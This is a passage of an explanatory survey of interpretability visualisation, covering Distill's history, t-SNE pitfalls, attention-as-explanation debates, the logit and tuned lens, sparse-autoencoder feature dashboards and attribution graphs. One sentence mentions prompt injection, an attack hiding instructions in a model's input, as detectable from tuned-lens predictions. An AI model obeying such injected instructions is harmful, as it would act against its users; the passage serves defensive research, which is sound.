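The article lists who did what. Alexander Mordvintsev made the first interface demonstrations in 2015, and Olah generalised them and added attribution in 2017. Katherine Ye prototyped the displays of attribution to positions, and Ian Johnson built the diagram of neuron groups. Arvind Satyanarayan made most of the final interfaces, with design help from Carter. Olah, Mordvintsev and Ludwig Schubert wrote most of the underlying software.

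The interface designers also worked on the ideas. Johnson helped to coin the term "semantic dictionaries", and Satyanarayan worked with Olah to turn the work into a grammar and write the text. These contributions support the article's claim that interface design can shape the methods as well as their presentation.

### Teaching readers to distrust a plot

Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) used interactive diagrams in *How to Use t-SNE Effectively* to teach readers how a popular display can mislead, rather than to introduce a new one. The essay appeared on Distill's website before the journal's official launch. Readers can run the algorithm on artificial datasets whose true structure they already know, and change the perplexity, which is roughly the number of neighbours per point.

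| Data | Perplexity | Plot |
|---|---|---|
| Two clusters, one ten times as spread out as the other | Several values | Two clusters of about the same size |
| 500 random points in 100 dimensions | 2 | What look like distinct clusters |
| A tight group inside one 50 times as spread out | 50 | The outer group becomes a ring |
| Points along a knotted loop | 2 | A circle in two runs out of five, a broken curve in the other three |

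The first result follows from the t-SNE formula. A neighbour's score depends on its distance divided by the width σ, which is larger where the points are sparse. Neighbours at distances 1 and 2 with σ = 1 get the same scores as neighbours at distances 10 and 20 with σ = 10, so the difference in spread is lost before the algorithm draws anything.

Distances between clusters are also unreliable. The essay uses three clusters of 50 points, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At perplexity 50 the plot shows this roughly correctly, but at lower values the clusters look equally far apart. With 200 points in each cluster, none of the settings tried gives a good result. This is probably because all 50 of a point's neighbours can come from its own cluster, so the scores contain almost no information about where the other clusters are. In a cluster of 50, a point has only 49 others around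 it, so some of its neighbours must come from outside the cluster.

Stopping the algorithm too early can also produce strange pinched shapes. The essay recommends running it until the plot is stable and comparing several perplexities. Plots of real data are harder to judge because nobody has the correct picture to compare them with, so a reader of the essay may doubt a cluster and still not know whether it is real.

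### Arguing from pictures of neurons

The Circuits thread was a growing collection of short Distill articles with critical comments from experts. Anyone could propose an article in its open chat channel, and earlier contributors helped decide what to include. In the opening essay, *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues made three claims that they called speculative: neural networks contain meaningful features, weights connect these features into circuits that people can understand, and similar features and circuits appear in different networks.

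Machine-learning papers usually support a claim with scores over a large set of examples. The articles in the thread instead examine a few neurons closely. Neuroscientists had already found curve detectors in the visual cortex of animals, so finding them in a neural network was not surprising. *High-Low Frequency Detectors* (2021) describes a less familiar family of neurons, which respond where fine detail on one side of a boundary gives way to smoothness on the other. Such a finding is useful evidence because researchers are less likely to read a feature into ambiguous pictures if they weren't expecting it. Another article investigates why pictures of the weights in the final layer of common image classifiers show horizontal bands.

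The most demanding test came in *Curve Circuits* (2021), which compared the handmade curve detectors with GoogLeNet's own. Both sets responded similarly to drawn curves across a range of curvatures and angles. Different weights can give the same outputs, so this alone does not prove that the two use the same algorithm. But the researchers had worked out the algorithm from the original weights before rebuilding it, and the copy would probably have failed if they had badly misread those weights.

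The third claim is harder to support with pictures, because pictures from one network cannot establish what other networks contain. According to *Distill*, a review in the newsletter Dynamically Typed, *Zoom In* gave substantive evidence for only the first two claims.

Readers also disagreed about how far the method could go. In a forum discussion of Olah and colleagues' essay, one writer welcomed its rigour and hoped that claims about a whole model could eventually be broken down into claims about circuits. Another objected by comparing networks to Conway's Game of Life, in which simple rules determine whether a square will be on or off based on its neighbours. Predicting one square's next state is trivial, but predicting the whole board many steps ahead takes a lot of computation. A network might likewise be hard to predict even if each of its circuits is easy to understand. A complete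 account of the curve detectors doesn't answer this objection, because they are only a small part of GoogLeNet.

### Was it a Google journal?

Some people saw Distill as a Google project from the beginning. Russell (2017) quoted Carter and Olah's statement that Distill was independent, but the article's headline was *Google Launches New Machine Learning Journal*.

Kent Anderson, a former journal publisher, developed the criticism in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Has Google Become a Journal Publisher* (2018). He was mainly concerned with conflicts of interest, though some later summaries present his article as a complaint that the launch was overhyped. He found no sign that Distill existed as a separate organisation, and the editors did not answer his questions. The first prizes were due that year, and he had seen no announcement of a winner.

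Anderson also counted 26 authors across the first ten articles, of whom 21 worked for Google and 12 had been editors. He must have been counting authorships rather than people, because he attributes six of the 12 to Olah, five to Carter and one to Satyanarayan, who became an editor only after his article appeared. Olah and Carter alone accounted for over 40% of the authorships, which supports Anderson's concern.

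As a safeguard, Distill's rules barred editors from reviewing their own articles and required an outsider to take over as acting editor. Justin Gilmer, who also worked on the sanity checks for saliency maps, was the acting editor for *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. The reviewers included Qiqi Yan, one of the creators of integrated gradients, so at least one reviewer was an expert in attribution.

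Stephen Downes replied to Anderson on downes.ca that researchers already took Distill seriously and that scholarly publishing was what needed to adapt. His point about the journal's reputation is fair, but it doesn't address the conflicts of interest.

### The hiatus

The editors announced a one-year break on 2 July 2021, and it later became indefinite. In the notice, Distill (2021), they explained that several volunteers had burned out and that they no longer believed in the journal's original purpose. They had hoped that journal publication would make institutions take interactive articles seriously. After four years, they thought that open-minded institutions valued good work wherever it appeared and that conservative ones hadn't changed their minds.

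They had also misjudged what was stopping people from producing such articles. The main obstacle was the amount of work and the rare combination of scientific and design skills required, and a new place to publish could not remove it.

Some of the Distill editors' duties conflicted. An editor might help an author for tens of hours and then have to decide whether to reject the article. If the help amounted to co-authorship, the editor could no longer judge the article independently. The editors thought their own articles were among the good things about Distill, but they had held several back to avoid appearing corrupt. Reviews had also become slow, and the editors worried that a Distill run half-heartedly would discourage others from starting something better.

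Distill's editors recommended that most authors publish their own work. David Ha and his collaborators had already published "World Models" as an interactive article on its own website, using Distill's free template. Authors could also submit to the visualisation workshop VISxAI.

### Evidence of influence

Distill's influence is easiest to trace in interpretability research. Borowski, Zimmermann and Geirhos, each with colleagues, designed experiments to test the kind of feature visualisation that the journal had promoted. They put this much work into testing it because other researchers relied on it, and their results were often unfavourable.

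Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, which began five months after Distill went on hiatus, acknowledges that it "builds heavily" on the Distill thread. Anthropic also released PySvelte, software for making interactive web diagrams from Python, the language most machine-learning researchers use. The new thread keeps the format but is not published in a neutral venue. Olah had argued in 2017 that a site belonging to one person or organisation gives outside contributors too little credit, and that Distill would avoid this problem.

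Some of the journal's vocabulary also spread. LessWrong, a forum where many AI-safety researchers write, has a topic page called *Distillation and Pedagogy*. The page uses "distillation" to mean making a complex subject easier to understand, and it quotes *Research Debt*.

There is less evidence about what readers learned. Distill claims in its guide that its articles have tens of thousands of readers, but that doesn't show whether they understood more than they would have from a PDF. In 2016, the t-SNE essay warned about misreading distances between clusters, and *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* found in 2025 that analysts still commonly misread them. Many of those analysts may never have seen the essay, so the finding is stronger evidence that its reach was limited than that it failed to teach its readers.

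In *Distilling Research at Scale* (2025), written for the Topos Institute, Hamidah Oderinwale concludes that Distill has no successor. Oderinwale proposes diagrams that authors could embed in other articles, community editing, as on Wikipedia, and a shared sponsor to register web articles so that others can cite them. Oderinwale also wants projects to measure whether readers understand more, which could help persuade funders to pay for explanations.

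Opening articles to everyone does not guarantee that people will contribute. Oderinwale notes that most papers on alphaXiv, a site where readers can comment on research papers, have no comments. Reusable diagrams would save authors some programming, but Olah and Carter had argued that explaining an idea well often means reworking it, and authors would still have to do that themselves.

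## What replaced the image when models read text?

Most of Distill's articles on neurons and circuits dealt with networks that classify photographs. A network that reads text has no photograph to mark up, so researchers marked up the text itself. They coloured words or characters according to numbers inside the network, and drew lines between words to show attention. In 2020 the logit lens added a table of the model's provisional predictions of the next word.

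### Colouring text by one unit's activation

Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained networks to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux source code. These networks were recurrent, meaning they read one character at a time and carry a set of numbers forward from each step to the next. The type they studied most closely, long short-term memory (LSTM), stores some of these numbers in memory cells. At each character a cell updates its value c:

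c(new) = f × c(old) + i × g

The cell keeps a fraction f of its old value and adds a fraction i of a new value g.

A cell that tracks quotation marks is easy to design. At the opening mark, f = 0, i = 1 and g = 1, so the cell's value becomes 1. Inside the quotation, f = 1 and i = 0, so the value stays the same. At the closing mark, f = 0, i = 1 and g = −1, so the value becomes −1. Karpathy and his colleagues wanted to know whether training on real text also produces such cells.

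To find out, they printed passages of text and coloured each character by the value of one cell, squeezed into the range from −1 (red) to +1 (blue). One cell was blue inside quotation marks. Others switched on inside code comments or inside the brackets after an "if", and one grew stronger with deeper indentation. Another started high on each line and faded until the next line break, so it tracked the length of the line. The formula allows this if f is slightly below 1. With f = 0.97, for example, about 9% of the starting value is left after 80 characters.

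The quotation cell stayed on through a passage of about 230 characters, although training propagated errors back through only 100 characters. Karpathy and colleagues suggested that the cell had learned from shorter quotations and generalised to longer ones.

Coloured text is easy to read because each character's colour represents a single number. But the researchers chose these cells because they were interpretable, so the examples show that such cells exist, not how common they are. The display is also ambiguous in the way dataset examples are, since a cell that is blue throughout a quotation might be responding to something else common in dialogue. The colour doesn't show that the network used the cell, either. The LSTM predicted some characters much better than a model limited to the previous 20, especially where the answer depended on distant text. This is consistent with it using long-range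 memory, but doesn't connect the improvement to any particular cell.

### Saliency over words

A unit's activation shows what the unit detected, but not which words led to the network's answer. *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2015) adapted Simonyan and colleagues' gradient method to sentences from film reviews. Each word was a vector of 60 components, so the heatmaps had 60 cells per word. For "I hate the movie", the values were highest for "hate" in all three networks. The clearest map came from a bidirectional LSTM, which reads the sentence in both directions.

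Colouring the words themselves requires one number per word. For a network that reads a sentence and reproduces it, Li and colleagues averaged the absolute gradients over each word's 1,000 components. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, used a different calculation, which amounts to multiplying each component of the word's vector e by its gradient, adding up the products and ignoring the sign of the total:

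g = |Σⱼ eⱼ × ∂y/∂eⱼ|

where y is the network's output. The two methods disagree on the invented gradients for "dull" and "plot" from earlier, here with invented word vectors added:

| Word | Vector | Gradient | Average, ignoring signs | Vector times gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dull | 2, 1, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0, 0, 0 | 0.225 | 1.8 |
| plot | 1, 1, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The average measures sensitivity, while the product comes closer to measuring contribution. A reader who sees only the coloured words can't tell which one the software used.

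*Notes on Deep Learning for NLP* (2018) interprets the gradient as showing which words need the least change to alter the class score the most. But words can't change slightly the way pixels can, so the gradient is a poor guide to what replacing one word with another would do.

Li and colleagues found that saliency failed on one of their own examples, "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". The map for their simplest network gave high saliency to the second clause and almost none to the first. Yet the network classified the sentence as very negative, and it classified the second clause alone as positive with high confidence. The network must therefore have relied on the first clause. They concluded that the gradient may be too rough an approximation for such a complicated function.

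They also tried a gradient-free method that scores each word by how far its vector lies from the sentence's average vector. It highlighted sentiment words well. But the score uses only the word vectors, so the resulting map can't show what later layers do. Randomising all of those layers would leave it unchanged.

Saliency over words can also be manipulated, as the hand-drawn cat showed for digits. *Visualizing and Explaining Language Models* (Braşoveanu and Andonie, 2022) reports that other researchers showed almost all of one popular toolkit's explanations could be manipulated, for instance by creating large gradients for irrelevant words.

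### From one attention grid to 384 patterns

Attention seemed to avoid the problem of reducing a vector to one number, because an attention head already gives each token a single weight. In 2014, Bahdanau and colleagues displayed the weights of one translation network as a grid. Belinkov and Glass list similar displays for summarising text, comparing sentences and matching social-media users.

Transformers have far more attention patterns to draw. BERT-Large, a language model from 2018, has 24 layers with 16 attention heads each, so it produces 384 patterns for every text. Jesse Vig built BertViz to show them at three levels of detail, and described the tool in *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model* (2019).

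| View | What it draws | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attention-head view | Lines between two copies of the text, with a colour for each head and thicker lines for larger weights | A head that links each word to the one before it |
| Model view | A small picture of every head's pattern, with a row for each layer and a column for each head | Heads that compare two sentences, recognisable by a cross-hatched shape |
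| Neuron view | The numbers from which one head calculates its weights | A head whose weights fade with distance |

Vig used the attention-head view to look for gender bias in GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. After "The doctor asked the nurse a question", one head linked "She" strongly to "nurse" and "He" more to "doctor". The text GPT-2 then wrote made the same associations. This attention pattern suggests where the bias might come from, but Vig did not change the head to test whether the text would change too.

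The neuron view comes closest to showing how a pattern arises. Each token has a query vector q, which the head uses when that token gathers information, and a key vector k, which it uses when other tokens draw on that token. The head multiplies q and k component by component, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the number of components. It then turns these scores s into weights:

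weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ)

In the head whose weights decreased with distance, the queries were nearly the same for every word except the first, so the pattern hardly depended on the text. A few components of the vectors seemed to produce most of the effect.

### Why the thickest line can mislead

Three tokens with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then multiplies each weight by a third vector, the token's value vector, which holds the information to be moved. BertViz did not show value vectors, and Vig left them to future work. Suppose the first token's value vector has a length of 0.1 and the others have a length of 1:

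| Token | Score | Exponential | Weight | Length of value vector | Length of contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 | 0.1 | 0.07 |
| Second | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 1 | 0.24 |
| Third | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 1 | 0.09 |

BertViz would draw its thickest line to the first token, which has the largest attention weight but contributes the least. According to *Order in the Court* (2021), Goro Kobayashi and colleagues proposed also taking into account the size of the vectors that the weights multiply. For this reason, *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) presents software that shows an attention map and a contribution map side by side. The attention weights always sum to one, whereas the contributions sum to the head's overall importance, so the contribution map is nearly empty for a head of little importance.

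A token's vector may also contain information from other tokens by the time the head reads it. A line to "nurse" may therefore reflect information that an earlier layer moved there from "doctor".

### "Attention is not Explanation"

Jain and Wallace tested whether attention weights explain a network's answers. Most of their networks were bidirectional LSTMs with one attention layer, which gave each word a weight before the final prediction. The tasks included classifying film reviews, detecting diabetes from hospital discharge notes, answering questions and judging whether one sentence follows from another.

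If attention weights show which words mattered, they should roughly agree with other measures of importance. Jain and Wallace used Kendall's tau, a rank correlation, to compare the weights with gradients and with the change in output when they removed each word. With an LSTM, the average correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 across tasks. With a simpler network that processes each word separately before attention, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. They suspected that the LSTM lowered the correlation because it mixes information from all the words before the attention layer assigns weights. The heatmap still places each weight over a single word, even though the weight applies to this mixed information.

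In another experiment, Jain and Wallace kept the trained network but changed its attention weights. One film review contained the phrase "what a waste of time", and the attention map highlighted "waste". The network scored the review 0.01, which is clearly negative. They found other weights that highlighted "was" and still produced 0.01. Shuffling the weights at random typically changed the score by only 0.006. They argued that neither map is a reliable explanation, because the two highlight different words for the same score.

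For the other texts, they searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the prediction, and they often found them. The main exception was the notes of patients the network classified as diabetic. A few words in those notes strongly indicate diabetes, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

Jain and Wallace acknowledged that gradients are not a ground truth, and that disagreements about unimportant words may have lowered the correlations. They also accepted that an answer can have several good explanations, and that the network itself might be unlikely to produce the substitute weights.

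### "Attention is not not Explanation"

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the substitute weights. Jain and Wallace had shuffled the weights or searched for new ones separately for each text, after training, so no actual network had produced them. Film reviews in the data average 179 tokens, and a classifier combines the tokens' weighted vectors into a single score, so it is not surprising that many sets of weights lead to the same score.

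Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the networks needed attention by training versions that gave every word the same weight. They measured performance with the F1 score, which is high only if a classifier finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms. With equal weights, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task but barely changed on one set of news articles, from 0.964 to 0.960. They dropped both news datasets because changing the attention weights was unlikely to change the answers on such a task.

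They then trained eight copies of each network from different random starting points. On short film-review sentences, the copies had similar attention weights. But for patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot from copy to copy, which makes the large changes Jain and Wallace achieved there less impressive.

To see whether the weights carried useful information, they took them from the trained LSTM and gave them to a simple network that looks at each word separately. They also trained an adversary, a complete network that had to copy the original's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible. The table gives the simple network's F1 scores with each set of weights:

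| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Review sentences | Full film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The LSTM's weights were better than those the simple network learned for itself, so they are not arbitrary. The adversary's weights were much less useful on every task except the anaemia one, where they also differed least from the originals.

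These results show that attention weights contain information about which words help to predict the label, but not that the network's own answer depended on those words. The adversary's results support Jain and Wallace's warning. On full film reviews it classified as well as the original network (0.905 versus 0.902), although its attention weights were very different and were a poor guide to the useful words. Its heatmaps alone would give a misleading picture of a good classifier. However, Wiegreffe and Pinter found that such adversaries are more limited than the earlier experiment suggested. In one review, Jain and Wallace's method moved all the attention to a single arbitrary word, while the trained adversary still spread it over several.

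The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Wiegreffe and Pinter distinguish a plausible explanation, which makes sense to a person, from a faithful one, which matches what the network did. They think attention can provide plausible explanations, but they agree that their results should worry anyone who wants the one faithful explanation of a model's answer. Plausibility has to be tested on people, and neither paper did this.

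Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a similar position by changing the attention weights in trained classifiers. Larger weights sometimes had larger effects, but gradients often predicted the effects better. They concluded that attention is a noisy guide to importance. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that combining each weight with its gradient ranked the words better. Jasmijn Bastings and Katja Filippova asked in 2020 why researchers should use attention as an explanation when saliency methods exist. But Li and colleagues' sentence about the interesting plot shows that saliency can also miss words that decided the answer.

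These 2019 attention experiments all used classifiers, mostly with one attention layer. In a transformer with hundreds of heads, one head's attention pattern is an even smaller part of the calculation, so there is less reason to treat it as an explanation of the output. It can still be a good description of where that head gets its information.

### Reading the guesses between layers

Bau Lab points out that each probe needs a predefined set of labels. An anonymous blogger introduced the logit lens in 2020. It needs no labels because it uses the model's own output step, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score, or logit. The lens applies this step to earlier layers, as though the model had stopped there.

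Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, write the method as a change to the model's own formula. Let h be a token's vector after some layer, and W the table of numbers that converts a vector into scores. Each remaining layer adds an update to h, so the model computes

scores = LayerNorm(h + remaining updates) × W

where LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard size. The logit lens sets the remaining updates to zero:

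LogitLens(h) = LayerNorm(h) × W

Take an invented model with three layers, vectors of two components and a vocabulary of three tokens. To keep the arithmetic simple, leave out the rescaling. W gives "the" a score equal to the first component, "Paris" a score equal to the second, and "France" 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. After the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in", the lens might show:

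| After layer | Vector | "the" | "France" | "Paris" | Top guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 0 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.07 | the |
| 2 | 2, 1.5 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.19 | France |
| 3 | 0.5, 4 | 0.02 | 0.23 | 0.75 | Paris |

The middle columns give probabilities, calculated from the scores in the same way as attention weights. A full display repeats this at every token and prints the top guess in each cell, so the reader can see which layer the final answer appears at. In GPT-2, the guesses moved fairly steadily towards the final answer.

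The main criticism is that earlier layers need not store information in the form that the output step uses. Suppose layer 1 of the invented model stored its two components in the opposite order, and layer 2 switched them back. The model's answer would be the same, but the lens would show "Paris" after layer 1, "France" after layer 2 and "Paris" again after layer 3. Belrose and colleagues found evidence that the form of the vectors drifts from layer to layer.

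The lens also failed on some models. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21. In BLOOM and the small model OPT 125M, the top prediction in more than half the layers was often the token just processed rather than a plausible next one.

The logit lens's guesses can be biased even when they look sensible. Belrose and colleagues averaged the lens's probabilities over many texts and compared them with the model's averaged final probabilities. For most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of Kullback–Leibler divergence, while the final outputs of a small and a much larger Pythia model differed by only 0.0068 bits. A lens that favours certain tokens regardless of the text can't be read as a record of how the model revises its prediction in response to evidence.

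Their replacement, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer:

TunedLens(h) = LogitLens(A × h + b)

Training chooses the matrix A and the vector b so that the result matches the model's final output as closely as possible. This reduced the bias and gave more accurate predictions. Unlike the logit lens, however, it added a trained component, which could use information that the model itself ignores. Belrose and colleagues reduced this risk by training on the model's own output rather than on correct answers. They also found that the directions in the model's activations that most influenced the tuned lens tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output when removed. The sequence of guesses could also be used to detect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in the input, often with almost perfect accuracy.

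### Use in 2025 and 2026

Coloured text is now most common in feature dashboards, where it shows how strongly a sparse-autoencoder feature activates on each token. Captum and Inseq still support saliency over words.

Attention is still used as an explanation, despite the dispute. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that predicts which laws apply to a case and uses attention to pick out the relevant sentences. The paper repeats Wiegreffe and Pinter's argument that attention offers *an* explanation rather than *the* explanation. The model's developers also tested whether removing the sentences with the highest attention changed the predictions, and this test is better evidence than the weights alone.

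Researchers who study the inside of transformers more often use attention patterns and the logit lens as starting points for further tests. The software by Tufanov and colleagues includes both, but first selects the parts of the model that mattered for the chosen prediction, so that users do not have to look through every head. Newer tools of the same kinds are HeadVis, for attention heads, and the Jacobian lens, which is related to the logit lens.

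## How are a language model's features and circuits displayed?

Colouring text by a unit's activation works well when the unit responds to one thing, as the quotation cell in Karpathy and colleagues' network did. Most neurons in a large language model are polysemantic, meaning that the passages that activate one of them have no single subject in common. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) attributes this partly to superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons and so must spread each concept over many of them. Researchers therefore often display features instead of neurons.

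### More features than neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three subjects as directions, with songs as (0.6, 0.8), taxes as (0.6, −0.8) and France as (−1, 0). A passage about songs might produce activations of 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), and one about taxes (3, −4). The first neuron's activation is 3 for both, so colouring text by that neuron would give both passages the same colour.

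A sparse autoencoder looks for the directions. Its encoder turns the activation vector h into a list of feature activations z, and its decoder uses that list to build an approximation ĥ of the original vector. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, write this as

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction. The function σ removes negative values and sets most features to zero. Training adjusts the matrices W and the constants b to minimise

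L = ‖h − ĥ‖² + α L_reg(z)

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is an optional penalty on feature activity, and α sets how heavily it counts. For the two-neuron layer, an autoencoder could use the three directions in both its encoder and its decoder, with a ReLU as σ and no constants:

| Passage | Neurons | Songs | Taxes | France | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
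| Songs | 3, 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 3, 4 |
| Taxes | 3, −4 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 3, −4 |
| France | −3, 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | −3, 0 |
| Songs and taxes | 6, 0 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 0 | 4.3, 0 |

In the first three rows, one feature is active and the reconstruction is exact, even though there are more features than neurons. In the last row, the reconstruction is too small because the two directions interfere. The method works best when few features are active at once.

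Some autoencoders get this sparsity from the penalty. Others, called TopK, keep only the k largest scores and set the rest to zero. A third type, JumpReLU, learns a separate threshold for each feature. In their main experiments on GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues keep 64 of 16,384 features at each token. The full set of features is called a dictionary. Training finds a direction for each feature, but someone still has to work out what the feature stands for.

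### Reading a feature dashboard

The largest panel of a feature dashboard usually shows dataset examples, which are short passages with each token shaded according to how strongly the feature activates on it. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) took the examples in *Circuit Tracing* from public collections of text and chatbot conversations.

A histogram shows how often the feature takes each value. Most features are inactive on nearly every token. Even the features that reappeared most reliably in Gerasimov and colleagues' experiments were active on only 0.44% of tokens on average. If most of the histogram lies far below the values in the top examples, those examples show only a small part of what the feature does.

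Another panel lists the output tokens that the feature promotes or suppresses. The software multiplies the feature's direction by W, the table that converts vectors into token scores, as in the logit lens. In the invented model used earlier to explain that method, the score for "the" was the vector's first component, the score for "Paris" was the second, and the score for "France" was 0.8 times the first plus 0.6 times the second. A feature with the direction (−0.6, 0.8) would raise the score for "Paris" by 0.8, lower the score for "the" by 0.6 and leave "France" unchanged. The list covers only the feature's direct effect on the output, so it is more informative for features in late layers than for those in early layers, which mostly affect the output through other features.

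A person or, more often, another language model writes the label at the top, which is a short phrase. The easiest features to label are those in early layers, many of which respond to one word, and those in late layers that promote one word. The more abstract features in the middle layers are harder to label.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen and colleagues call their collection of examples a "feature visualization", which researchers shorten to "feature vis". In Distill, the same term meant a synthetic image. Chris Olah and Shan Carter, who founded Distill, also co-wrote *Circuit Tracing*, so the term changed meaning within one group of people.

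### The top examples can mislead

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how easily someone can misread a unit from its top examples. They gave the language model BERT sentences from four datasets and listed the ten that most activated a given neuron in the last layer. For neuron 221, the top sentences depended on the dataset:

| Dataset | Sentences that most activated neuron 221 |
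|---|---|
| Questions from the website Quora | Questions about the meaning of a song |
| Passages from Wikipedia | Historical events, starting with a date |
| Novels | A character taking an object out of a pocket or briefcase |

Any one of these lists would have suggested a clear but different meaning.

To find out how common this was, the researchers looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the software had chosen them. Two people judged each set. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons and 14% of the sets of random sentences. They also both found one in 82% of the sets for random directions, which there is no reason to think BERT uses. On average, a neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

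Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to how BERT's activations are arranged. Sentences on similar subjects lie close together, so the sentences farthest along almost any direction tend to be neighbours and to share a subject. The datasets occupy different regions, so each supplies a different group of neighbours. The annotators also contributed to the illusion, because some reported patterns far more readily than others.

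BERT's neurons still had some meaning. For each neuron and word, the researchers sorted the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the word became steadily more or less common as activation rose. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs showed this trend, compared with about 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four datasets, but that is still far more than chance would produce, because the coincidence would have to occur four times.

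Their remedy was to test every interpretation on several datasets. Anthropic's dashboards draw on several datasets too, and they include examples at intervals between a feature's maximum activation and zero. These weaker examples can show responses that the strongest ones hide. One feature that Ameisen and colleagues examined responds to "Michael Jordan" but more strongly to the word "synergy", so its top examples could hide its response to the basketball player. Sampling the whole range from Quora alone would not have been enough for neuron 221, because the weaker examples would also have been Quora questions.

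The BERT experiment tested neurons and random directions, not sparse-autoencoder features, which might be more consistent. However, Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Heap and others in which features from autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights still received plausible automatic labels. A convincing display is therefore not enough to show that the model has learned anything, as with the saliency maps that changed little after randomisation.

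In a narrow enough task, researchers can check every input instead of choosing examples. Ameisen and colleagues ran all 10,000 additions of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted each feature's activation as a grid, with one number on each axis. A feature that responds to a particular sum appears as a diagonal line, and one that responds to final digits appears as a regular lattice. On this task, the plot describes the feature completely. The researchers also used the plots to find mistakes in labels based on dataset examples. They had taken one feature to mean that the sum ends in 5, when it responded to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9.

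### Neuronpedia

Neuronpedia, a website created by Johnny Lin, hosts feature dashboards in one place. Each feature has its own web address, so a reader can check a claim about a feature by opening its page and looking for counterexamples. Researchers can embed the pages elsewhere, download the data, or change a feature's activation and see how the model's text changes.

In June 2026 the site ran more than 20 models live, according to *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* (Lin and Chanin, 2026). It had recently added 14 sparse autoencoders for models such as Gemma 4, Olmo 3 and Qwen 3.5, all with automatic labels. Most have at least 64,000 features, but each covers a single layer of its model. The site also held more than 36,000 dashboards for attention heads across 37 models, made with Anthropic's tool HeadVis.

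### Building an attribution graph

A dashboard shows one feature at a time, across many texts. An attribution graph shows how many features combined to produce one output on one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build it from a cross-layer transcoder. This resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of reconstructing its own input, it predicts the outputs of the model's feed-forward layers. Its features take their input x at one layer ℓ and contribute to the predicted output ŷ of that layer and every later one:

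a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(W_enc(ℓ) x(ℓ))

ŷ(ℓ) = Σ W_dec(ℓ′→ℓ) a(ℓ′), summed over all layers ℓ′ up to ℓ

A replacement model uses these predictions in place of the feed-forward layers. On prompts that an 18-layer test model answered correctly with no more than 80% confidence, its replacement had the same most likely next token 50% of the time.

The replacement model is too inaccurate for studying a particular answer, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. They add back the transcoder's error at every layer, and fix the attention patterns and the rescaling of vectors at their values in the original model. The corrected version gives exactly the original's output on that prompt. The corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models reach the output in the same way.

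The graph's nodes are the active features, the tokens of the prompt, the errors, and the likely output tokens. An edge from a source s to a target t has the strength

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the gradient of the target's score, before its threshold, with respect to that activation. It is the same activation-times-gradient product that Olah and colleagues used in GoogLeNet. There it was an approximation, but here the researchers have fixed everything non-linear between the features, so the edges into a feature add up exactly to its score. For example, if a "Dallas" feature has an activation of 4 and a weight of 0.6, and a "state" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.3, they contribute 2.4 and 0.6 to a "Texas" feature, for a total of 3.

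Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so software prunes the graph. It first turns the edges into shares, ignoring their signs. "Dallas" supplies 80% of the input to "Texas", and if "Texas" supplies half of the input to "Austin", the influence of "Dallas" along this path is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. With A now standing for the table of shares, the influence along paths of every length is

B = A + A² + A³ + …

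The software prunes the graph, keeping the nodes and edges that most influence the output. *Circuit Tracing* reports the results of pruning one graph to different degrees. Completeness measures how much of the nodes' input, weighted by influence, comes from sources other than errors and pruned nodes.

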